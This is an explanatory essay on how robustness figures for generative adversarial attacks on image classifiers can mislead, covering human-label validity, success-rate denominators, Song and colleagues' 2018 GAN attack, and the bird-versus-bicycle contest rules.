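# Adversarial attacks that generate new images: when their robustness numbers mislead

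## Generated attack images and the problem of their true label

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten labels, and one trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, has a thousand. The program computes a score for every label and returns the one with the highest score, even when none of them fits the image. A digit classifier given a photograph of a car still returns a digit.

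An adversarial example is an image made to fool a classifier, although a person would label it easily. Researchers use such images to learn how a classifier behaves when someone tries to mislead it, and how it might fail on inputs missing from its test set. The older method slightly alters the pixels of an image with a known label, so the tester knows the right answer in advance. A newer method has a generative model produce a new image. The tester then knows only which class the model was told to draw, and may mistake a flaw in the generated image for an error by the classifier.

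### Why a small change keeps the label

To a program, an image is a list of numbers. A digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, measures 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 brightness values; testers usually scale them to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A norm-bounded attack adds small amounts to these values. Write x for the original image, y for its label, f for the target classifier (the one under test) and δ for the list of changes. The attack looks for a δ such that

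f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, and the L0 norm is the number of changed pixels. The number ε is the budget. All images within distance ε of x form the norm ball around x. With the L∞ norm and ε = 0.1, the ball contains every image in which no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of the range from black to white.

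The tester gives x + δ the original label y without having anyone check it, on the grounds that ε is small. *RobustBench* (2020), which presents a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, takes its budgets from earlier work that chose them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. This assumption can fail. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people also misclassify many of the images that defeat the strongest classifiers of small photographs. Where the assumption holds, one human label covers every image in the ball, so the attack can try millions of them without further labeling.

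Norm-bounded tests usually report robust accuracy, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines as the share of samples whose prediction stays correct under any change of size at most ε. Checking every point within ε of an image is infeasible for most networks, so testers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images on which the attacks fail. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains that the result is an upper bound, because someone may later find a stronger attack, which can only lower the figure. If the labels are right, a norm-bounded test can therefore err only by overestimating robust accuracy.

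### How a generator makes an image, and how an attack searches it

A generative model learns from a collection of images to produce new ones like them. Attacks have used three families of these models. All three start from a latent vector, a list of numbers that the model turns into an image. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) runs the same attack with all three and describes how each works.

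A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image into the mean and spread of a distribution, the model draws a latent vector from that distribution, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the vector. Training penalises poor reconstructions and pushes the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution, which is why a small step in latent space usually changes the image only slightly.

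A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two networks, but training sets them against each other. The generator turns random latent vectors into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. A GAN's images are often more realistic than a VAE's, but its training is less stable, and it can end up producing only a few kinds of image.

In a diffusion model, training adds noise to real images step by step until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the steps. To generate a new image, the model starts with noise and removes it in stages. This takes much longer than a single pass through a GAN but gives the most convincing results on complicated subjects.

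A tester usually wants images of a particular class. A conditional generator takes the class as a second input, so that g(z, y) is the image it makes from latent vector z and class y. Many GANs accept a class label, and text-to-image diffusion models accept a written prompt. Maryam and colleagues used VAEs without a class input, so they encoded a test image with a known label and searched outward from its latent vector. In both cases the attack has an intended label, which is the class requested from the generator or the class of the starting image.

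The attack then searches over z. Maryam and colleagues start with a latent vector whose image the target classifier labels correctly and make random variants of it. Each variant's score is the classifier's confidence in the intended class minus its highest confidence in any other class. The search keeps the variants with the lowest scores, recombines them and repeats the process. It stops when a score is negative, which means the classifier is more confident in another class than in the intended one.

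That score does not depend on what a person would see in the image. A vector that changes the image from a 3 towards an 8 lowers the score just as well as one that produces an unusual 3 that the classifier gets wrong.

### The human label becomes something to measure

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, who searched a GAN for digits and faces that classifiers get wrong, gave a definition that does without the norm ball. They write o(x) for the label that people give to image x. The letter stands for oracle, the software tester's name for whatever supplies the right answer. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image x, among those that people can label, for which

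o(x) ≠ f(x).

Norm-bounded adversarial examples satisfy this too, along with three further conditions: x lies within ε of some test image, people give both images the same label, and the classifier classifies the test image correctly.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. The attack must start from an existing image that the classifier labels correctly, and its changes must be imperceptible, meaning that when people rate how modified an image looks, the average for attack images stays within a set tolerance of the average for originals. The true label o(x) is the one that annotators choose most often. This definition excludes images made from scratch, which have no original to compare with.

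In a norm-bounded test, an image's true label o(x) comes from the labelled image it is close to. Without the norm ball, o(x) is unknown for every new image. The attack shows that f(g(z, y)) ≠ y, meaning the classifier's output differs from the intended label, but the tester wants to know whether f(x) ≠ o(x). The two conditions are equivalent only if the generated image really belongs to class y.

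When z is random, a good generator nearly always draws the intended digit. But an attack reports only the images on which the classifier's output and the intended label disagree, and a mistake by either the generator or the classifier can cause that disagreement. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a generator draws the wrong digit 2% of the time, and that the classifier errs on 1% of the correctly drawn digits. Among 10,000 random images, about 200 show the wrong digit. The classifier labels nearly all of these correctly, and so contradicts the intended label. It also mislabels about 98 of the correctly drawn digits. A tester who collects disagreements ends up with roughly 298 images, about two-thirds of which are the generator's mistakes.

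A directed search may do better or worse than that. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) describes the extreme case, in which a generator trained for the attack ignores the intended label and produces images of the class the attacker wants the classifier to output. The classifier would then be correct every time the attack appeared to succeed.

The problem also arises with models that answer questions about images. In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) test such models by editing the image, the question or both. They list three reasons why a changed answer may not be a failure: the right answer may have changed with the input, the input may have stopped making sense, or the new answer may be correct but missing from the reference list. They gave each suspected failure to an automated judge, which first decided, without seeing the tested model's output, whether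 the old answer still held. The judge confirmed only 81.7% of the suspected failures, even though filters had already removed the edits most likely to change the answer.

### What can be wrong with a generated image

A digit classifier may output 5 for an image that the generator was supposed to draw as a 3. Whether the classifier is wrong depends on which digit people see in the image.

People may see a digit other than 3 in the image. If they see a 5, the classifier's answer of 5 is correct. If they see an 8, the classifier is wrong, but it did not misread a 3 as the attack claims.

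The image may also be ambiguous, like a stroke halfway between a 3 and a 5. Attacks tend to produce such images. A search that stops as soon as the classifier's output changes ends near the classifier's boundary between two classes, and if the classifier is good, people start to hesitate at about the same place. An ambiguous image can't show that the classifier made an error, because there is no agreed correct label. Fazlija and colleagues therefore exclude images with several defensible labels. Otherwise, an attacker could claim success by moving the output from one defensible label to another.

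When the true label of a generated photograph is unclear, the cause is often a second object in the image. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, asked people whether a generated image contained the true class, the model's prediction, both or neither. If the answer is "both", the classifier has named something that is in the image, so it is hard to count the prediction as an error.

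People may also see no digit at all in a generated image. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human can confidently assign it a label from the task. They contrast classifiers with ordinary software. A square-root function for positive numbers should raise an exception when given a negative one, but an animal classifier given a photograph of a car still returns an animal. Similarly, if an image shows no digit, every label a digit classifier can return is wrong, so its output can't be used to measure how well it distinguishes digits. Arguably the classifier should reject such an image, but checking whether it does requires a different test.

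If a generated image looks artificial but is still plainly a 3, the claimed error stands. Riccio and Tonella separate realism from validity with the example of a digitally modified dog, which may look very unrealistic but remain recognisable as an animal. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), however, suggest in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* that stylised or cartoon-like images are arguably not valid test inputs even when the object is identifiable, and Song and colleagues describe the images that people can label as those that look realistic. Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of the test. A tester can ignore the artificial look when checking whether the classifier can misread a recognisable 3, but should give little weight to an error on a cartoon when estimating how often the classifier will fail on images from a camera.

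To test whether the synthetic look of generated images itself causes errors, Sivakumar and colleagues prompted one diffusion model with only the name of an ImageNet class. Accuracy on these images fell by no more than 1% compared with real photographs, and in some cases it rose. This is good evidence about the model's ordinary output, but it does not cover the odder artefacts that a search through latent space may produce and a plain prompt rarely would.

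### From misclassified images to confirmed errors

Most generated attacks keep only the images on which the classifier's output differs from the intended label. The reported success rate among them is 100% by construction and so carries no information. The figure of interest is the human-confirmed success rate, the share of attack images that are misclassified and that people also place in the intended class. When all the images are misclassified,

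human-confirmed success rate = (share of images that are valid) × (share of valid images that keep the intended label).

Studies often report label preservation among valid images only, and a reader who mistakes that number for the attack's success rate will overestimate how often the attack succeeds. In one run by Maryam and colleagues, with a diffusion model and MNIST digits, the attack changed the classifier's output on 87 images. Human assessors agreed that 35 of them (40.2%) were valid, and 12 of those 35 (34.3%) kept the intended digit. Therefore, only 13.8% of the 87 images were valid and kept the intended digit.

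In a hypothetical example, an attack uses a generator to produce 1,000 images intended to show a 3, and the classifier labels each one as some other digit. People then look at all the images.

| What people see | Images | Is the classifier wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A 3, as intended | 420 | Yes |
| Another digit, the same one that the classifier outputs | 190 | No |
| Another digit, and not the one that the classifier outputs | 90 | Yes |
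| No agreement, or no decision | 120 | Nobody can tell |
| No digit | 180 | No right answer exists |

The first three rows hold the 700 valid images, which are 70% of the total. Of these, 420 (60%) keep the intended label, so the human-confirmed success rate is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. If the tester drops the 120 ambiguous images before calculating, the rate rises to 420 out of 880, or 47.7%, even though the attack and the classifier are the same.

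Studies treat doubtful images differently. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which their two assessors disagreed. Weissl and colleagues let people answer "Unsure" and report the share of such answers as a separate result. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from generated images, had a middle category, "partly class", for images in which an annotator recognises parts of the class without being sure of it. Song and colleagues collected five answers per image and took the majority. This method can give an image a firm label on a vote of three to two, so some ambiguous images may be counted as confirmed errors.

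The usual count makes the opposite mistake with the 90 images in the third row. The generator was meant to draw a 3, people see an 8, and the classifier outputs 5. The classifier is wrong, so the image satisfies o(x) ≠ f(x), but the usual count excludes it because it does not show a 3. Including these images raises the classifier's error count from 420 to 510.

The count leaves out some errors. If the intended label is 3 but people see an 8, a classifier that outputs 3 is wrong. Its output matches the intended label, though, so the search treats the image as an unsuccessful attempt.

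Whether to count the 90 depends on the purpose. An attacker who needs a forged 3 that a machine reads as a 5 has no use for an 8. A tester who wants to find the classifier's faults should keep them, but can do so only if the survey asked people to name what they saw. Song and colleagues gave people a button for every label and one for "N/A", so their survey recorded this. Weissl and colleagues asked whether an instance of the intended class was present, with the answers yes, no and unsure, so a "no" does not show whether the classifier was right.

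### Success per image found and success per attempt

Even a human-confirmed attack success rate may have the wrong denominator for comparison with robust accuracy. In a norm-bounded test, the denominator is all test images, including those on which the attack failed. For a classifier that gets every unaltered test image right, attack success rate equals one minus robust accuracy (*RobustBlack*, 2024).

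Attacks that generate images often run until they have collected a fixed number of misclassified images. In one experiment, Song and colleagues produced 1,000 of them per digit and reported the share that people confirmed. That share measures success per misclassified image found and excludes attempts that produced no misclassified image.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, report both kinds of figure. They blended latent vectors of two classes in a GAN until the classifier's output changed, and stopped when they had 25 such images. They also varied truncation, a setting that pulls latent vectors towards their average, which makes the images more typical and less varied. The adaptive version adjusts this setting for each starting vector, or seed. Three of their MNIST runs compare as follows.

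| Truncation | Seeds tried | Images found | Confirmed by people | Per image found | Per seed tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 504 | 25 | 11 | 44% | 2.18% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 455 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 4.39% |
| Adaptive | 161 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 9.31% |

The same 11 images amount to 44% or to about 2%, depending on the denominator. The ranking changes too, since the fixed setting is best per image found, while the adaptive one is more than twice as good per seed. The labels on such figures also need checking. The paper defines its fault detection rate as a share of the validated images, but the percentages under that heading are validated images divided by seeds.

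Only success per attempt has the same form as one minus robust accuracy. If the 1,000 images in the constructed example came from 5,000 attempts, the 420 confirmed errors are 42% of the images but 8.4% of the attempts. A reader who compared the 42% with a table of robust accuracies would infer that the classifier withstands the attack in 58% of cases, although 91.6% of attempts produced no confirmed error.

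The comparison is still rough, because the attempts start from the generator's own images instead of a shared test set, and because an "attempt" has no fixed size. In a norm-bounded test, ε limits how much the attack can change an image. In a latent-space search, the designers choose the step size and number of iterations, so a per-attempt success rate means little without them. With the larger of their two step sizes, Maryam and colleagues changed the classifier's output in at least 97% of attempts for every model and dataset they used.

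An unconfirmed attempt is also weak evidence in the classifier's favour, because the search stops at the first change of output. If the image that changed the output is ambiguous, the search has ended before it could find a real error nearby. The confirmed rate per attempt is therefore a lower bound on what the attack could have achieved. One minus that rate is an upper bound on robustness to the attack, as in the norm-bounded case, provided the human labels are sound. The unconfirmed success rate gives no bound, because missed errors make the classifier look too robust, the generator's mistakes make it look too fragile, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

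## Song and others, 2018: searching a GAN for misclassified digits and faces

In 2018, Song and colleagues published an attack that searches a GAN's outputs for images that a classifier gets wrong. They tried it on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, which their classifier sorted into male and female). They picked these tasks because people find the labels easy, and then paid people to label every attack image. The paper therefore reports human-confirmed success rates, which range from 84% to 92%. These rates are fairly reliable as descriptions of the images that the search returned, but they are a poor measure of how weak the classifiers are.

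### A GAN that takes a class

The conditional generator is part of an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), a design from *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016). The discriminator predicts each image's class and whether the image is real or generated. Training rewards the generator when the discriminator predicts the class that the generator was given as input.

Song and colleagues use two separate functions: a critic that scores how real an image looks, and an auxiliary classifier c that estimates the probability of each label. They train the generator to do well on both. For the label 3, it therefore learns to produce images that the critic scores as realistic and c classifies as a 3. People would usually, but not necessarily, call these images 3s too. The group trained the GAN on all the images in each collection, including the test images, assuming that an attacker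 can gather plenty of data. They trained their own classifiers only on the training images.

### The loss and the search

An attack starts with a source class y, which is the intended label, and a target class t, which the classifier should output instead. The program draws a random latent vector z⁰ and then adjusts z, starting from z⁰, by gradient descent on the loss

−log f(t | x) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − r, 0) − λ₂ · log c(y | x), where x = g(z, y).

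Here f(t | x) is the target classifier's confidence that image x belongs to class t, c(y | x) is the auxiliary classifier's confidence in the intended class, and m is the number of entries in z. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts.

Lowering −log f(t | x) raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label t. An untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong label, so it replaces t with the wrong class that has the highest confidence.

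The distance term, with weight λ₁, is zero while every entry of z stays within r of its starting value, and beyond that it grows with the excess. Song and colleagues justify it mainly as a way to get varied images, since searches from different starting points might otherwise all end at the same one. It also helps to preserve the label, because the image at z⁰ probably shows the right class, and so do most images close by. On MNIST r was 0.1, a tenth of the standard deviation of the entries. But the limit is soft. In the targeted MNIST attacks λ₁ was 50, so moving every entry another 0.1 beyond the limit adds 5 to the loss. Raising the classifier's confidence in the target class from 0.7% to near certainty subtracts about 5, so a search can still leave the neighbourhood if it has to in order to reach the target class.

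The auxiliary term, with weight λ₂, penalises images that c does not classify as y, and it is the only part of the loss that checks the class of the finished image. Song and colleagues hypothesised that c and f would be relatively uncorrelated, so an image that fools f but that c classifies as y would tend to belong to y. The paper's appendix lists λ₂ = 0 for all four MNIST attacks and λ₂ = 100 for SVHN and CelebA. On MNIST, therefore, only the class input to the generator and the soft distance limit kept images looking like the intended digit.

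Later accounts overlook this. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* describes the attack as requiring the auxiliary classifier to agree on the label, then compares its own MNIST result with a figure that Song and colleagues obtained with the auxiliary classifier's term switched off. Because the term was off, Song and colleagues' MNIST results are not evidence that an auxiliary classifier preserves labels.

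In an optional variant, the search also adds noise to the generated image and adjusts it together with z. The noise can change each pixel by at most 0.03 for SVHN and CelebA and 0.3 for MNIST. Song and colleagues reason that small noise doesn't change the label. But 0.3 is the largest change per pixel that the attacked MNIST network was trained to withstand, so on MNIST this variant amounts to a full norm-bounded attack on top of the latent search.

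### Five workers per image

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the images ten at a time. Five workers voted on each image and were told to click "N/A" if it did not look legitimate or fitted no class. As a check, Song and colleagues also had workers label real MNIST digits. The majority vote matched the known label for 99.6% of these, so the workers could read clean digits and mostly did the job properly. The check did not cover malformed digits, house numbers or faces.

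### Results against certified and adversarially trained classifiers

The first targets were two MNIST classifiers with certified defences. Such a defence comes with a mathematical proof that, for a given image, no change within the budget ε can alter the classifier's output. With ε = 0.1, Kolter and Wong's certificate covers 94.2% of test images, so norm-bounded attacks of that size can succeed on at most 5.8%. For the defence of Raghunathan and colleagues, the maximum is 35%.

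For each classifier, Song and colleagues used untargeted attacks without noise to collect 1,000 misclassified images per digit. The table gives the percentage of images in which a majority of workers saw the intended digit.

| Intended digit | Raghunathan and colleagues | Kolter and Wong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
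| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| All | 86.6 | 88.8 |

These rates do not contradict the certified ceilings printed beside them, though a reader could easily conclude that the proofs had failed. A certificate covers the norm ball around a particular image, and most generated images lie far outside any such ball. One of the paper's conference reviewers called the comparison "somewhat misleading" for this reason and asked for a more explicit warning. In the published version, Song and colleagues write that the result does not mean the original defence is broken, because they consider a different threat model. They claim only that a certificate for small changes gives no protection against an attacker who can supply a new image.

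The other targets had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images with their original labels. The reference attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard norm-bounded method that changes an image in many small steps towards a wrong answer and brings it back within the norm limit whenever a step exceeds it. Song and colleagues made 100 images for each pair of source and target classes.

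| Network | Accuracy on real images | PGD success | Confirmed, no noise | Confirmed, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The noise had no consistent effect. CelebA has two classes and therefore only two source–target pairs, so by the stated design each of its rates is based on 200 images and has a sampling error of four or five percentage points. The drop from 91.1% to 86.7% could be chance. Also, with only two classes, the classifier is right about any image that people place in the target class.

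### What the averages hide

In the attack on the defence of Raghunathan and colleagues, people saw a 1 in fewer than half of the images meant to show one. That digit accounts for about 38% of the unconfirmed images against each of the two certified classifiers. Without it, the averages rise to 90.8% and 92.3%.

A likely reason is that a 1 is a single stroke. The search cannot change it much without turning it into something else, so the classifier seldom errs while the image is still plainly a 1. The published table does not split the 517 unconfirmed 1s into other digits and "N/A" answers, so the count may leave out some real errors.

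The majority labels also hide how often workers disagreed. All five workers agreed on only about half of the attack images, and the highest rate was about 55%, for CelebA. Since about 85% of images counted as confirmed, roughly a third of all images must have been confirmed by a split vote. If Song and colleagues had required unanimity, no confirmed rate could have been much above one half.

That would probably have been too strict, because careless clicking can produce the same pattern. If each worker independently chose the majority label 87% of the time, all five would agree on only about half the images, even if none were ambiguous. The votes on real digits could show whether carelessness was the cause, but the paper reports only how accurate the majority vote was on those digits, not how often it was unanimous.

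A separate experiment tested realism by showing workers an attack image beside a real digit and asking them to pick the synthetic one. They were right in 76.8% of pairs for the attack on Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier and 78.2% for the attack on Kolter and Wong's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who recognised the synthetic digit in just over half the pairs and guessed at the rest would score about the same as the workers.

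For comparison, Song and colleagues raised PGD's budget to 0.31 and 0.2, where PGD fooled the two classifiers about as often as their own attack did. Workers spotted those images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, so the generated digits were harder to detect, but this has little to do with whether their labels were correct. One reviewer said the PGD images looked like ordinary digits on a fuzzy background, while the generated ones looked distorted.

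Fazlija and colleagues list the paper among those whose human studies offer no statistically significant insights. They are concerned with whether people notice an alteration, and there the criticism is fair, because the paper gives neither the number of pairs nor a margin of error. The criticism applies less to the MNIST labels, which cover 10,000 images per certified classifier. The sampling error on the overall rates is below one percentage point, so there is more uncertainty about how to interpret a split vote.

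### Why 85.2% cannot stand beside 10.4%

The table of adversarially trained networks shows 85.2% alongside PGD's 10.4% for the same MNIST network. Song and colleagues warn that the figures are not directly comparable, because the PGD attack was untargeted and limited to small changes. They do not mention that the two rates also have different denominators.

The pseudocode in Song and colleagues is a loop that draws a starting vector, takes a fixed number of gradient steps (500 for this network) and checks only whether the classifier outputs the target class. If it does not, the program discards the image and restarts from a new random vector, with no limit on the number of restarts. An image passes the check even if z has drifted far from z⁰ or the auxiliary classifier rejects it. The 85.2% is therefore a rate per misclassified image found. The paper does not report how many restarts the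 images took, so readers cannot calculate the rate per attempt.

PGD's figure comes from *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a public contest to attack this network. PGD ran on all 10,000 MNIST test images with a budget of 0.3, 100 steps and 50 random restarts, and left the network with 89.62% accuracy. The network misclassified 1,038 images, including about 160 that it got wrong before any attack. The best contest entry by 2021 lowered accuracy only to 88.00%.

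Suppose someone instead left out the 8,962 images on which PGD failed, showed people the other 1,038, and reported the share that still looked like the original digit as PGD's success rate. That rate might well be above 90%, and PGD would appear to be the stronger attack.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, supply part of the missing information by rerunning the latent search against sixteen MNIST classifiers and reporting how often it changed the classifier's output. The rates range from 43.6% to 87.8%, so they must include failed attempts. Nobody labeled the images, so these are reported rather than human-confirmed success rates.

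Four of the sixteen classifiers had undergone adversarial training with PGD, like the network in the contest. On three of them, the latent search succeeded in 80.7% to 87.8% of cases and PGD in 5.9% to 36.2%. On the fourth, PGD succeeded more often, in 81.1% of cases against 44.5% for the search. Multiplying these rates by the 85.2% would be wrong because the networks differ. But on one network the rates were 84.6% for the search and 5.9% for PGD, and a gap that wide would remain even if many of the images were mislabelled. Song and colleagues conclude broadly that training against small changes does not protect a network from a latent search. This is probably right for most such networks, though the size of the effect remains unknown.

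One experiment in the original paper does have a sound denominator. Song and colleagues took the images that had fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network, kept those whose labels workers had confirmed, and tested five other classifiers on them. The images had human labels, and the search had not selected them for errors by these five classifiers, so the results are ordinary accuracies. On the images without noise, a standard network scored 92.7% and the certified classifier of Kolter and Wong 84.3%, compared with 99.3% and 98.2% on real digits. On the images with noise, the scores were 73.8% and 63.0%.

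These failures are much milder than you would expect from the headline rates. A network that was not used in the search agreed with the workers' labels on more than nine in ten of the noise-free images, which also supports those labels.

Relying on the intended label can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. A later paper, *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, reports that adversarial training on about 19,000 images from the original code quickly stops the attack. Those images presumably carried the generator's intended labels, so if one was meant to be a 1 but looked like a 7, the network learned to call it a 1. An image like that then no longer counts as a success for the attack, even though the classifier has become worse.

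### No human labels for ordinary GAN images

Song and colleagues had workers label real digits and attack images, but not images that the AC-GAN generates from random latent vectors without any search. The human-confirmed rates are valid without this control, but it is needed to explain why workers did not confirm 11% to 13% of the attack images. If people recognise the intended digit in 99% of images made without search, the search causes nearly all of those failures, and a tighter distance limit might help. If they recognise it in only 88%, the search does little harm and the remedy is a better generator. The realism test lacks the same control, so workers may have noticed the general look of GAN images rather than the effect of the attack.

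A classifier can check the labels of generated images in place of people. In *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024), a classifier assigned the intended label to 99.5% of the digits from an unattacked diffusion model, though it classified 2% of the 7s as 3s. This result is reassuring about the generator only if the classifier is reliable, which is what an attack is meant to test.

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, included the human control. Their method alters the internal activations of BigGAN, a generator of ImageNet classes. Five judges voted on each unaltered image before seeing an altered version, and the experiment continued only if most of them saw the intended class. In a typical run the judges rejected about 53 of 192 unaltered images, or 28%, even though the target classifier had already given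 every one the intended label. A thousand ImageNet classes are far harder to generate and to tell apart than ten digits, so the AC-GAN's own error rate was surely lower. But the result shows how large the generator's share of the errors can be, and that people may not see the intended class in an image even when the generator and classifier agree on it.

*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) provides a similar baseline for realism. Workers mistook 74.7% of a GAN's unattacked images for real photographs, compared with 74.3% and 70.8% for two kinds of attack image. Workers would have judged most of the rejected attack images fake even without the attack.

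A good baseline would have shown how much damage the search does, but people would still have had to judge the images it returned. *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (2019) explains that an AC-GAN tends to generate too few images near the boundary between classes, because its training rewards images that the auxiliary classifier can label easily. Random samples would therefore look cleaner than the real data, while a search for misclassified images favors unusual ones.

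### The argument that the classifier is usually at fault

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to trust their images. They argue that when the classifier contradicts the intended label, the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the generator. They present this as one possible explanation, and it relies on strong assumptions.

The argument begins with a linear function that turns p inputs into q outputs through a table of weights W. The weights are random, independent of each other and no larger than K in size. If each input changes by at most ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average change in the outputs is no more than

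4εK √( p (p log 2 + log(1/δ)) / q ) + εKp.

This bound grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs. For small changes, a linear function approximates a real network, and Song and colleagues believe, without proof, that the same relationship holds there. A generator turns a short latent vector into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores, so the generator's output should change less than the classifier's. If a small step in z changes the classifier's answer, the image has probably kept its class and the classifier has misclassified it.

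The formula does not support this as it stands. Each output is a sum of p products, each of which can change by at most εK. So each output, and therefore the average, can change by at most εKp, whatever the weights. The bound above is εKp plus a positive quantity, so it is weaker than this simple limit, and the number of outputs appears only in the unnecessary added quantity.

Assuming that the weights average zero repairs the proof. The term εKp then drops out, and what remains does fall as outputs are added, dropping below the simple limit once there are about a dozen outputs. For a generator with 128 latent entries and 784 pixels (Song and colleagues do not give the length of their latent vector), the repaired bound is about 15εK. For a digit classifier the limit is 784εK. Both numbers are upper bounds, so the larger one does not show that the classifier's scores actually move far.

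The argument also concerns only the average change over all pixels, which can be small even when the label changes. A few strokes in the right place can turn a 3 into an 8 while most of the image stays black. Training also gives the generator's weights a structure that random weights lack. Some directions in latent space have to change the picture a great deal, or the GAN could not draw varied digits. The search reaches only images that the generator can draw, so the classifier's weakness against arbitrary changes to 784 pixels is largely irrelevant.

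A GAN can generate images unlike any it was trained on. In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) chose such images and searched for latent vectors that would reproduce them. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, produced recognisable copies of images from five other collections. The method also worked on AC-GANs with the class input held fixed. Nearly all the latent vectors passed statistical tests designed to distinguish them from ordinary random draws, so a vector that looks typical can still produce an atypical image.

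These searches could move anywhere in the latent space, whereas Song and colleagues penalised moving far from the starting point. The labels may therefore have been preserved more because of this penalty than because of any inherent stability in the generator. The experiments agree with the appendix that shorter latent vectors gave the search less control. On CIFAR-10 with normally distributed vectors, the average squared error of the copies was 0.0106 with 100 latent entries and 0.0037 with 512.

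*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* reports that, for a GAN that nobody had tuned or searched, people saw the intended digit in 66% of the images on which Kolter and Wong's classifier contradicted the intended label. The classifier was at fault more often than not, as the appendix predicts, but by a modest margin. The 86.6% and 88.8% from the latent search fit the prediction better. The rates for single digits do not fit it. People confirmed 96.8% of the 8s and 48.3% of the 1s, but the argument gives no reason for the rate to vary by digit.

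## Two contests that set rules for which images count

Song and colleagues chose their own rule for labelling attack images, but a contest with prize money needs a rule that both sides know in advance. Two public contests have had such rules. The 2018 organisers decided to discard every image on which the judges were not unanimous. The 2021 organisers accepted a majority vote, then scored each image on its quality compared with the original.

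### Birds, bicycles and the right to abstain

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which defenders submit classifiers and attackers submit images. The classifier only has to tell birds from bicycles. The group wanted a task that requires machine learning, but where people can reliably label any image and existing networks make no mistakes on ordinary test photographs.

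*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) describes a contest in which attackers can inspect the classifier's code and trained weights and submit any image of a bird or a bicycle. It mentions photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models, so a GAN search like that of Song and colleagues would have been a legal entry.

The classifier can answer "bird" or "bicycle", or it can abstain. It may abstain on any attack image without penalty. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the organisers planned to test each classifier on a private set of clean photographs. It had to answer at least 80% of them, with no wrong answers. Once a classifier passed, a single confident error on a valid attack image would break the defence.

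A classifier can sensibly abstain on the ambiguous images that latent searches tend to produce near the boundary between two classes. If it does, the attacker has to keep searching for an image that still clearly shows its original class but that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

The rules do not reward good judgement about when to abstain, though. A classifier could recognise ordinary photographs and abstain on everything else, including unusual but genuine birds. The organisers reserved the right to run extra tests for overfitting to their private set, but they explicitly allowed a classifier to abstain on all adversarial inputs. They also discard doubtful images, such as a bird riding a bicycle, so a classifier is not penalised for labelling one "bird" with full confidence. Brown and Olsson say they wanted to make the challenge as easy as possible for defenders.

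### The test for an unambiguous image

At least three paid judges review each submitted image. Each judge rates separately whether it contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle, on a four-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". A judge who picks a definite answer also states that they are confident no other judge will guess the opposite. The image counts only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other.

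The largest bird or bicycle must also fill at least half the image, with no part cropped or hidden. It must be real, so drawings, toys and sculptures are excluded, but photorealistic renderings are allowed.

An attack succeeds if the image passes this test and the classifier confidently outputs the other class. The intended label isn't used in scoring, so if a generator draws a bicycle when asked for a bird, a classifier that outputs "bicycle" is not counted as wrong.

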